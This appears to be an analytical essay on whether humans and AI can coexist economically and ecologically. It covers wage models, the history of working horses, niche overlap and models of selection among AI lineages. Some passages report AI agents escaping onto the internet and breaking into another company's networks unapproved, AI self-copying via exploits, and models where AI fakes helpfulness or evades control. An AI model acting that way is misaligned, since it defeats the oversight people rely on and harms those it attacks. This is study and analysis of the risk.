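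In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if computers could do all work and computing power kept growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality. An economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes ever more expensive, but it can grow without more supplementary work. In the long run, computers do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work.

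People still earn wages in this model because each hour they work frees computing power for something else. The most they can earn is the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. The human in the example can earn up to a tenth of what an hour of the AI's computing power is worth.

Restrepo explains that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, Ricardo's principle doesn't require AI to specialise in research and leave all the care to people. A small human workforce can't meet a huge AI economy's demand for care, so AI provides care as well, and the price of care settles at the amount of research the AI gives up to provide it. In the example, that is 5 units of research, the highest price the human could get. The human gets the entire gain from trade but still earns only a tenth of what the AI does.

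Smith expects the value of AI's time to rise without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, if computing power limits automation, the value of computing power instead falls as more becomes available, and eventually levels off. Total wages rise during the transition and then stop growing, while the economy keeps expanding, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴ in total. On those figures, eight billion people would contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of all computation.

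Smith's view has more support if AI also does the science. Each unit of computing power then becomes more productive as knowledge accumulates, and Restrepo's equations imply that wages would rise too, though more slowly than output. Both versions assume that the amount of computing power needed to replicate a person's work eventually stops falling. If engineers kept finding ways to do the same work with less computing power, the maximum a person could earn would keep falling.

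Labour's share of income can fall without reducing workers' total pay. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, but output is about a third higher than it would have been without AI. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026) emphasises that total labour income is therefore almost unchanged. However, fewer people share that income, because nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenario also ends with people still doing more than half of today's cognitive work, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI did all of it.

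### When AI needs the same land

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But this argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or energy, the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

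Such a zone would be something like a refuge in Hutchinson's sense, and people could keep it only if they held on to the land. Restrepo thinks the harm would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, since people own the land as well as their labour. Someone who owns no land would need a share of those rents.

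Barnett uses a standard production function to show how fixed land can lower wages:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output. If AI can replace workers, adding AI has the same effect as adding labour.

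Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies the labour supply by a hundred and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84 per cent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage still falls by 37 per cent, because the amount of land is fixed. A 58 per cent improvement in technology would then return the wage to its original level.

That seems achievable with a hundred times as many workers, some of them scientists, and Barnett thinks technology could well keep wages up for many years. But he expects innovation to slow as it approaches physical limits, while AI continues to multiply. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his personal guesses rather than results from the model.

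Smith agrees about the danger. Like Moravec, he thinks AI could make energy too expensive for people, who need it as much as AI does, unlike computing power. He mentions the cash crops thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s, when markets directed local resources to rich people far away. In his 2026 clarification, he says the real economic danger is that AI will take the land and energy people need, and he favours laws to limit this. He thinks most governments would step in before people starved. He and Barnett therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and comparative advantage doesn't resolve their remaining disagreement.

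### What happened to the horses

In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of human workers to the recent past of working horses. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how horses initially did well as transport improved. A horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways replaced most long-distance coaches, cutting daily coach services between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to 1 in about three years. But they also brought so many goods and passengers to stations that the number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

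Then the internal combustion engine arrived, and it could eventually replace horses in nearly every job. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950, and 85 per cent by 1960.

Horses had a comparative advantage throughout. In the essay's example, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10. A farmer who owns both should have the horse plough one acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if that extra haulage earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

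Feed even became cheaper, with the price of hay falling by half between 1910 and 1930. Horses also needed stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time, and the essayist suggests in the comments that tractors did little to reduce those costs. Similarly, AI could make food cheaper and still leave people unable to afford housing.

A population can shrink drastically without anyone setting out to destroy it. Federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 6 per cent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940. Presumably many of the others died of old age and their owners didn't replace them.

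Maxwell Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025) argues that humans are in a different position from horses. His three reasons, which appear in a discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, are that engines were perfect substitutes for horses but AI is not a perfect substitute for humans, that people can use new technology and capital while horses can't, and that people own the AI and will spend the proceeds on things other people make.

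His point about substitutes may hold only for a while. Early tractors were also poor substitutes for horses, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

The canals show that technology can make a horse more productive, though people can use a far wider range of tools. Those tools must also improve quickly enough. In a simple model from the author's comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, wages hold steady only if technology that helps human workers improves at least a third as fast as technology that replaces them. If the technology that replaces workers improved by 10 per cent a year, the technology that helps them would need to improve by about 3.3 per cent.

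The most important difference between people and the horses that tractors replaced is that people can own property. Someone who owns part of the AI economy can live well even if their wage is 10 cents an hour or nothing. But many people own very little, and Smith worries that AI might one day successfully demand ownership of its own means of production.

### Is cognition one ability?

Smith, Barnett and Restrepo all consider a future in which AI can do every kind of work, but the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that no single AI will ever be better than humans at everything. He sees intelligence as a collection of many abilities, with no single scale for ranking minds. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it smarter than a human. He also thinks every mind involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose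 mind can't match specialised ones at their own tasks.

Kelly may be right that intelligence has many dimensions, but AI could still surpass people on all of them. A general-purpose system would only have to beat the human at each task, not the best specialised machine. The tasks could also be divided among several systems. Kelly observes that machines as a class can beat an individual human at any physical feat, although no one machine can beat an average human at all of them. An AI lineage could likewise include many specialised models, and employers could use a different one for each job.

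Uneven abilities do affect what people can earn, because the human wage depends on the task where AI's lead is smallest. In the worked example, the AI is 100 times better than the human at research but only 10 times better at care, so an hour of human work is worth a tenth of an AI hour. If the AI became 100 times better at care too, the human hour would be worth a hundredth of an AI hour, and neither side would gain from trade.

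AI improved quickly across a wide range of tasks up to late 2026. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. The highest score on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, also rose again that month. Such an index can show broad improvement, but it doesn't prove that the benchmarks measure one ability.

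Some of the unevenness in AI's abilities remains. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* reported that AI was still failing at more than 95 per cent of remote freelance projects. It also cited METR research suggesting that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years.

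AI therefore seems to lag most in long, open-ended projects, especially where people can't easily check the result. These gaps give people work now, but METR found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so a gap that someone bases a career on will probably narrow.

### Does competition lead to specialisation?

Competitors sometimes avoid each other by specialising. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Yuhao Li (2026) tested whether computer programs would specialise without being told to. Groups of eight learning programs made predictions in six domains, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and New York taxi traffic. Each domain switched between four or six conditions, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather. In each of 500 rounds, every program chose one of five prediction methods, and only the one with the best result learned from the round. Its affinity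 for the condition in which it had won also increased.

Li measured specialisation on a scale from 0, for a program equally attached to every condition, to 1, for a program attached to only one. Programs averaged 0.747 across the six domains, compared with 0.127 for programs that chose methods at random. With four conditions, a program scoring 0.75 has roughly 92 per cent of its attachment on one condition, if the rest is spread evenly.

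That figure included a bonus for winning in a program's preferred condition. Without the bonus, the average fell to 0.329, equivalent to about 70 per cent on one condition. This is still well above the random score, so Li concludes that competition alone can produce specialisation and that the bonus only strengthens it.

But other design choices favoured specialisation too. Li defined the conditions by hand and picked methods that worked well in different ones. The competition was winner-take-all, and Li expects softer competition to weaken specialisation. Winning in a condition directly increased a program's affinity for it, so early luck could reinforce itself.

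A bigger problem with applying this experiment to humans and AI is that all the programs started out equally able and none could die out. With eight programs and at most six conditions, some had to share a favourite condition, but the losers stayed in the group. The experiment suggests that evenly matched competitors may divide up the work, but it can't show whether a much weaker competitor would find anything left to specialise in, or could survive on what it found.

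### Roles that only a human can fill

People might be safer in roles where being human is part of what the customer wants. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger propose looking for "human-compatible equilibria", economic and social roles in which there is little or no incentive to replace a human with an AI. Their simplest example is a game in which the other party asks "Are you human?" and pays only those who are. They ask whether any other kind of game would make a human irreplaceable in practice.

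Critch and Krueger give three reasons why roles for people may be hard to find. People may be too slow, they may make worse decisions, and they can't produce a record of their internal processes for inspection, as a computer can. This could matter a great deal if the machines in an economy deal only with partners they can verify. Critch and Krueger suggest building a program that predicts a person's decisions very accurately, then checking whether an AI dealing with that program would have any reason to replace it. If not, the AI might also have a stable relationship with the person.

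Economists have looked for similar roles. One suggestion, from the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026) with Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, is a "relational sector", in which a person's involvement is part of the value. Restrepo is less hopeful about some of these jobs, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He thinks live performance and hospitality are more likely to stay with people.

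If patients insisted on a human carer, AI care at 5 cents a unit would no longer be a substitute, and the human's hourly wage would no longer be capped at 10 cents. The wage would then depend on how many people wanted human care and how much they could pay. Horse racing and pony rides still require horses, but they never employed nearly as many as tractors replaced. Charles Dillon, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, warns that no law of economics guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. A village where everyone worked as a therapist for the others would still have to buy food from whoever owned the land.

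## If their niches differ, can humans and AI both persist?

A separate niche would protect people from competitive exclusion, but many species disappear for other reasons. The brown tree snake reached Guam shortly after the Second World War, probably in a ship's cargo. Within about forty years it had wiped out most of the island's native forest birds by eating them. The snakes didn't go hungry when birds became rare, because they could eat lizards.

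Ecologists classify the relationship between two species by how each affects the other. In competition, each harms the other. In amensalism, one species harms another but is itself unaffected, as when cattle trample insects on the way to water. In parasitism, one species benefits by harming another. In mutualism, both benefit, as bees and flowers do.

The Lotka-Volterra equations can represent all four relationships if the competition coefficients are allowed to be zero or negative. A negative coefficient means that each member of one species increases the number of the other that the environment can support. The table uses the earlier carrying capacities of 1,000 and 800.

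| Relationship | Effect of species 2 on species 1 (α₁₂) | Effect of species 1 on species 2 (α₂₁) | Species 1 settles at | Species 2 settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 800 | 400 |
| Mild amensalism | 0.5 | 0 | 600 | 800 |
| Severe amensalism | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Parasitism | 0.5 | −0.25 | 533 | 933 |
| Mutualism | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1,280 | 1,120 |

In the severe case, 800 members of species 2 limit species 1's growth as much as 1,200 of its own members would, so species 1 dies out. Species 2 gains nothing from this and may use none of the same resources. A species can do this kind of damage through niche construction, by changing the surroundings that another species needs. Chesson's measures can't distinguish this case from the other amensal case, in which species 1 survives, because overlap and the fitness ratio are zero in both.

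A parasite or predator that depends on a single species usually declines before it can drive that species extinct. This limit did not apply to the snakes on Guam, which did not depend on a single species.

### Do extinctions come from contests of intelligence?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the claim that more intelligent species eliminate less intelligent ones, which leads some people to expect AI to eliminate humans. Their main counterexample is the Late Devonian, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

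Richards and colleagues list three ways in which one species eliminates another: competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and altering its climate or habitat. They argue that AI can't currently do any of these on its own, because people supply its resources, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how much its data centres pollute. They think mutualism is far more likely than competition, since a superintelligent AI would presumably understand that it needed people as much as people need plants for oxygen.

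They accept that this could change if machines ran the whole supply chain themselves. But they expect getting there to take a long time, partly because robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and they think people could intervene at each major step.

A species doesn't need intelligence to cause extinctions, although intelligence seems to have helped humans cause many. Two of the three listed routes to extinction require no shared resource, so AI could endanger people even if it never competed with them.

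The comparison with plants is only partly reassuring. People can't live without plants, but they have still cleared forests and driven some plant species to extinction.

Checkpoints protect people only if people notice them and are willing to stop. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), no human knew of this or had approved it. A company might also notice a checkpoint and pass it anyway, because stopping alone would give its rivals an advantage.

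### Escaped AI as an invasive species

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggested that AIs could become like an invasive species and outcompete humans. Perrigo's *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (2026) applied the comparison to the Hugging Face incident. But an invasive species has to keep reproducing in its new home. The agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, so someone could have found the machines and switched them off. In October, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps not far away.

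In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish AI that people breed under their own control from AI that evolves in an open environment. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how near it is. They answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They also warn that controlled breeding could go wrong, because people judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

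Copying files isn't enough to sustain a population. Even if an AI population did establish itself, we couldn't infer from the comparison with invasive species how it would harm people. The invasive snakes on Guam, for example, ate the birds rather than competing with them.

### Selection among AI systems

AI systems could also become harmful by competing with one another. Hendrycks's informal 2023 argument starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options and will do better whenever it can gain from an undetected crime. Other companies then copy it. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

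He adds that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, leaving plenty of time for selection to work. None of this requires AI and people to need the same resources, since the companies' systems compete for customers while people suffer from the crimes.

The weaker step in Hendrycks's argument is from selection to selfishness. People have been selecting dogs for thousands of years, which has made them friendlier than wolves. Whether selection makes AI selfish depends on what gets a system copied, which the argument describes only in words.

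### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao model this question mathematically. The individuals in their model are "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances that inherit the same behaviour form a lineage. A self-directed instance puts everything it earns into making more instances, while an aligned instance gives up a fraction c of its output to provide a service to people. Each lineage passes on the share of its instances that are aligned.

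Helping only disadvantages an instance in a normal cycle of training and deployment. But in each cycle, instances that share weights, hardware or a power supply all fail together with probability p. People then restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people reward systems that help them.

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, shared failures occur in 5 per cent of cycles, helping reduces output by 10 per cent, and people restore only helpful instances. A lineage that never helps doubles every cycle until the first failure, which wipes it out. If all its instances help, a lineage multiplies by 1.8 in a normal cycle and loses nothing in a failure. If half help, it multiplies by 1.9 in a normal cycle and loses half its instances in a failure. Over many cycles the half-helping lineage grows fastest, by an average of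 about 78 per cent a cycle, compared with 75 per cent when all instances help. Helping works like insurance against failures, and the best policy here is for some instances to help, but not all.

If people offer only restoration, the share of helpers that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Here h_A is how well the lineage can restore itself and h_H is how much restoration people can give. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second allows for self-directed instances that people restore by mistake, and the third for restoration that the lineage can manage alone. The table applies the formula to the same example.

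| Accuracy of human rewards (s) | AI can't restore itself | AI's capacity is 20% of humans' | AI's capacity is 40% of humans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% help | 31% | 12% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0 |
| 80% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, helping disappears if people's accuracy is below about 74 per cent, even if AI can't restore itself at all. It also disappears once AI's capacity to restore itself reaches about 53 per cent of people's, however accurate they are. If shared failures occur in only 2 per cent of cycles, insurance is worth less, so the two thresholds become about 86 per cent accuracy and 20 per cent of people's capacity.

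When people restore every system equally, selection never favours helping people, however much AI depends on them. A lineage that helps people thrive bears the whole burden of doing so, but every AI lineage benefits, including those that did nothing. This is a problem for Richards and colleagues' expectation that dependence will lead to mutualism.

People can strengthen the incentive by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times, with data, hardware or money. If helpful systems can expect enough extra reward to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favours helping at all times. If helping takes 10 per cent of a system's normal output and people identify helpful systems with 90 per cent accuracy, the reward would have to be at least 12.5 per cent of normal output.

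### How the incentive can disappear

An AI lineage could use some of its output to learn to repair itself. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours whichever kind of insurance gives more protection for the same resources. Once self-repair gives more protection, the share of helpers drops abruptly to zero.

Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any improvement in technology. Suppose people can do a fixed amount of restoration after each failure, and each AI instance's own capacity starts at 10 per cent of what people can offer it. With perfect accuracy, about 40 per cent of instances help. If the AI population grows fourfold, each instance can expect only a quarter as much from people, so its own capacity rises to 40 per cent of what they can offer it. The share of helpers falls to 12 per cent, and it reaches zero when the population is a little over five times its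 original size.

This loss becomes permanent if AI can keep growing with very little human help. If it can't, shared failures keep reducing its numbers. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations of this case, helping returned each time the population shrank.

In this version of the model, a shortage of human repair work can limit AI lineages, but people don't compete with them for it. Elsewhere in their paper, Lo and Zhao assume that one repair serves every copy, as a software patch does, so adding copies doesn't reduce the human support each one gets. Real AI systems probably need both kinds of repair, since an electrician's work can't be copied the way a patch can.

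People can also become less accurate at judging which systems deserve help. Judging takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the results. If those who make the effort gain nothing extra, selection among humans eliminates them. Lo and Zhao treat this carefulness as a heritable trait, so it would change slowly, over human generations. But companies have a similar incentive to leave the checking to someone else, and they could respond within months.

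### Where the harm to people comes from

So far the model explains when AI helps people, but not why people would die out if it didn't. That result depends on a separate equation for the growth rate of the human population:

human growth = γ + Λ(ν) × [fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

γ is the growth rate without AI, and f is the share of instances that help. Λ measures people's exposure to AI, which rises with ν, the size of the AI population relative to the human one. β₊ is the benefit from helpful activity, and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity.

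Lo and Zhao assume that the harm term, β₋, is greater than zero. The equation contains no land, energy or other shared limiting resource, and humans without AI would multiply forever at rate γ. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they didn't derive the harm from a model of production or resource use. It could equally represent lost farmland, pollution or war.

If β₋ were zero, the AI population could grow without limit and never reduce the human population. The model can therefore show what would follow if self-directed AI harmed people, even when the two populations share no resources, but it isn't evidence that such harm would occur. Self-directed AI that people restore by mistake resembles a parasite. Once it no longer needs people, the relationship becomes amensal, meaning that the AI harms them but is unaffected by them.

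Help from some AI instances may also be too little to keep humans alive. If exposure can grow without limit and the AI population can outgrow humans without their support, humans can survive alongside it only if the share of helpers exceeds β₋/(β₊ + β₋). This threshold is a third if self-directed activity does half as much harm as helpful activity does good. The 31 per cent in the first row of the table would fall just short, and the human population would shrink to zero.

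Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of parameters in which AI couldn't restore itself, and selection produced enough help in 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward in normal times of 20 per cent of output raised the figure to 36.4 per cent, and choosing more favourable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the required share raised it to 99.7 per cent. Nobody has measured the parameters and the ranges are only illustrative, so these figures aren't probabilities of human survival. But the large effect of rewards suggests that relying on gratitude after rare disasters is a poor strategy.

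### Why dependence prevents elimination in the model

In the model, AI that can't restore itself at all can't drive the human population to zero, even when too few instances help. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer systems, so each shared failure cuts the AI population more deeply. The smaller AI population does less harm, and people recover. In one simulation, the share of helpers stayed at 20 per cent when 32 per cent was required. The human population fell, the AI population collapsed, and then both grew again.

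The proof offers people limited protection because it shows only that their number doesn't approach zero, not that it stays high. Lo and Zhao's equations also let a population shrink to any fraction of its former size and recover, whereas a very small real population can die out by chance. The result also holds only if AI can't repair itself at all, so it wouldn't protect people from an AI lineage that could run even a basic supply chain.

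Once AI can restore itself well enough to keep growing, the outcome may depend on luck. In another set of simulations, a growing human population could restore more AI systems, which made helping more worthwhile, but the growing AI population also did more harm. Humans won this race within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs that differed only in when failures occurred. In one run that humans won, AI suffered five shared failures in the first human generation, compared with one in a run that humans lost. The extra failures gave people time, much as changing seasons can interrupt competition among plankton.

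### Can people simply control AI's reproduction?

People can also influence selection directly by refusing to deploy systems that harm them. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a warning that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help AI escape. Lo and Zhao reach a less sweeping conclusion. In their example, an instance loses 10 per cent of its output if it genuinely helps, 15 per cent if it fakes helping, and 20 per cent if it escapes control. People misjudge one instance in ten.

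If people then cut the reproduction of systems they judge harmful by between about 12 and 56 per cent, genuine helpers do best. Selfish systems do better if the penalty is weaker. If it is stronger, mistaken punishment harms helpers so much that fakers do better. The width of this range depends on how burdensome each strategy is assumed to be, and no penalty would work if faking were no more burdensome than helping.

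Control also has to last. Suppose helping reduces an AI lineage's reproduction by 5 per cent per generation, failures are rare, and people stop both penalising selfish systems and rewarding helpful ones. After 50 AI generations, roughly one human generation, the ratio of a lineage that always helped to a purely selfish one would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

### A model of governed mutualism

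Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, assumes that humans and AI each supply something the other needs. The model follows this exchange through physical, psychological and social layers, and includes governance that keeps the system stable and penalties for conflict. Chakraborty proves that, under stated conditions, humans and AI settle into a single state of coexistence and return to it after disturbances.

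In simulations, governed mutualism led to a high score for coexistence and very little domination. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination, benefits that stayed small, or AI with little freedom to develop. Lo and Zhao similarly found that penalties can be too weak or too strong. The agreement is suggestive, but neither model uses measured values for the strength of control.

The two models differ more in what they allow to change. Lo and Zhao describe Chakraborty's work as a study of equilibrium and stability, whereas they themselves ask whether the behaviour behind a mutualism can survive selection. A partnership that recovers from every disturbance while both sides cooperate might still fail when a lineage appears that takes the benefits without helping. Bees and flowers face this problem too, since some insects bite through the side of a flower to take its nectar without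 pollinating it.

### Could humans and AI merge?

All these models treat humans and AI as two populations. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether the two might merge into a single individual, as two kinds of microbe did when complex cells began. The descendants of one of those microbes are now the cell's mitochondria, and natural selection acts on the combined cell. In a merged human–AI individual, people might provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Asking which would exclude the other would then make little more sense than asking whether a cell will exclude its mitochondria.

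Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of such a merger. AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get. People train AI, which then changes how they behave, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions.

But close dependence isn't enough to create a new individual. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, a later article from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection could act on the combination. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests this might happen if parents' AI devices passed their algorithms to the children's devices, so that a child inherited both its parents' genes and their AI.

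Nothing much like this happens now. People switch between models that companies replace every few months, and children don't usually inherit a particular one. A successful model also spreads to millions of unrelated users, so its success doesn't depend on any one family's.

Humans could survive a merger with AI but keep little of what they value. Mitochondria have survived for well over a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes and can't live outside the cell. Hochberg doesn't think a loss of autonomy is necessarily threatening, because many of evolution's great transitions involved such a loss and led to more stable forms of life. But a merger may threaten the parts even if the whole is more stable. Shi (2026) also points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that an evolutionary merger doesn't imply a shared mind.

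Szathmáry has a different transition in mind. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes him as warning that evolving AI could replace humans or at least dominate them. Rainey and Hochberg also recognise that AI evolving on its own could become uncontrollable. Even if some people merged with AI, those who did not might still have to compete with the merged beings.

### Which conclusions depend on niche overlap?

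Only some of these conclusions depend on niche overlap. Stuff South Africa reports that one risk of evolving AI is that it will outcompete people for resources, which can happen only if both need the same scarce things. If they didn't, AI could still eliminate people in other ways.

Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI requires only that AI systems compete with each other. Lo and Zhao's conditions for helpful AI concern accurate rewards and dependence on human repairs, so they could hold whether or not human and AI niches overlapped. Their prediction that people could die out requires some kind of harm, and competition for land is only one possible source. Chakraborty's mutualism depends on what humans and AI supply to each other, and a merger in Rainey and Hochberg's sense depends on shared inheritance.

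The source of the harm affects which remedies would work. If AI threatened people only by using up farmland, moving its solar panels to the desert or to orbit could remove the threat. But that would do little to stop an AI from attacking people or releasing a dangerous pathogen, because it could do either without occupying the same places or using the same resources as people.
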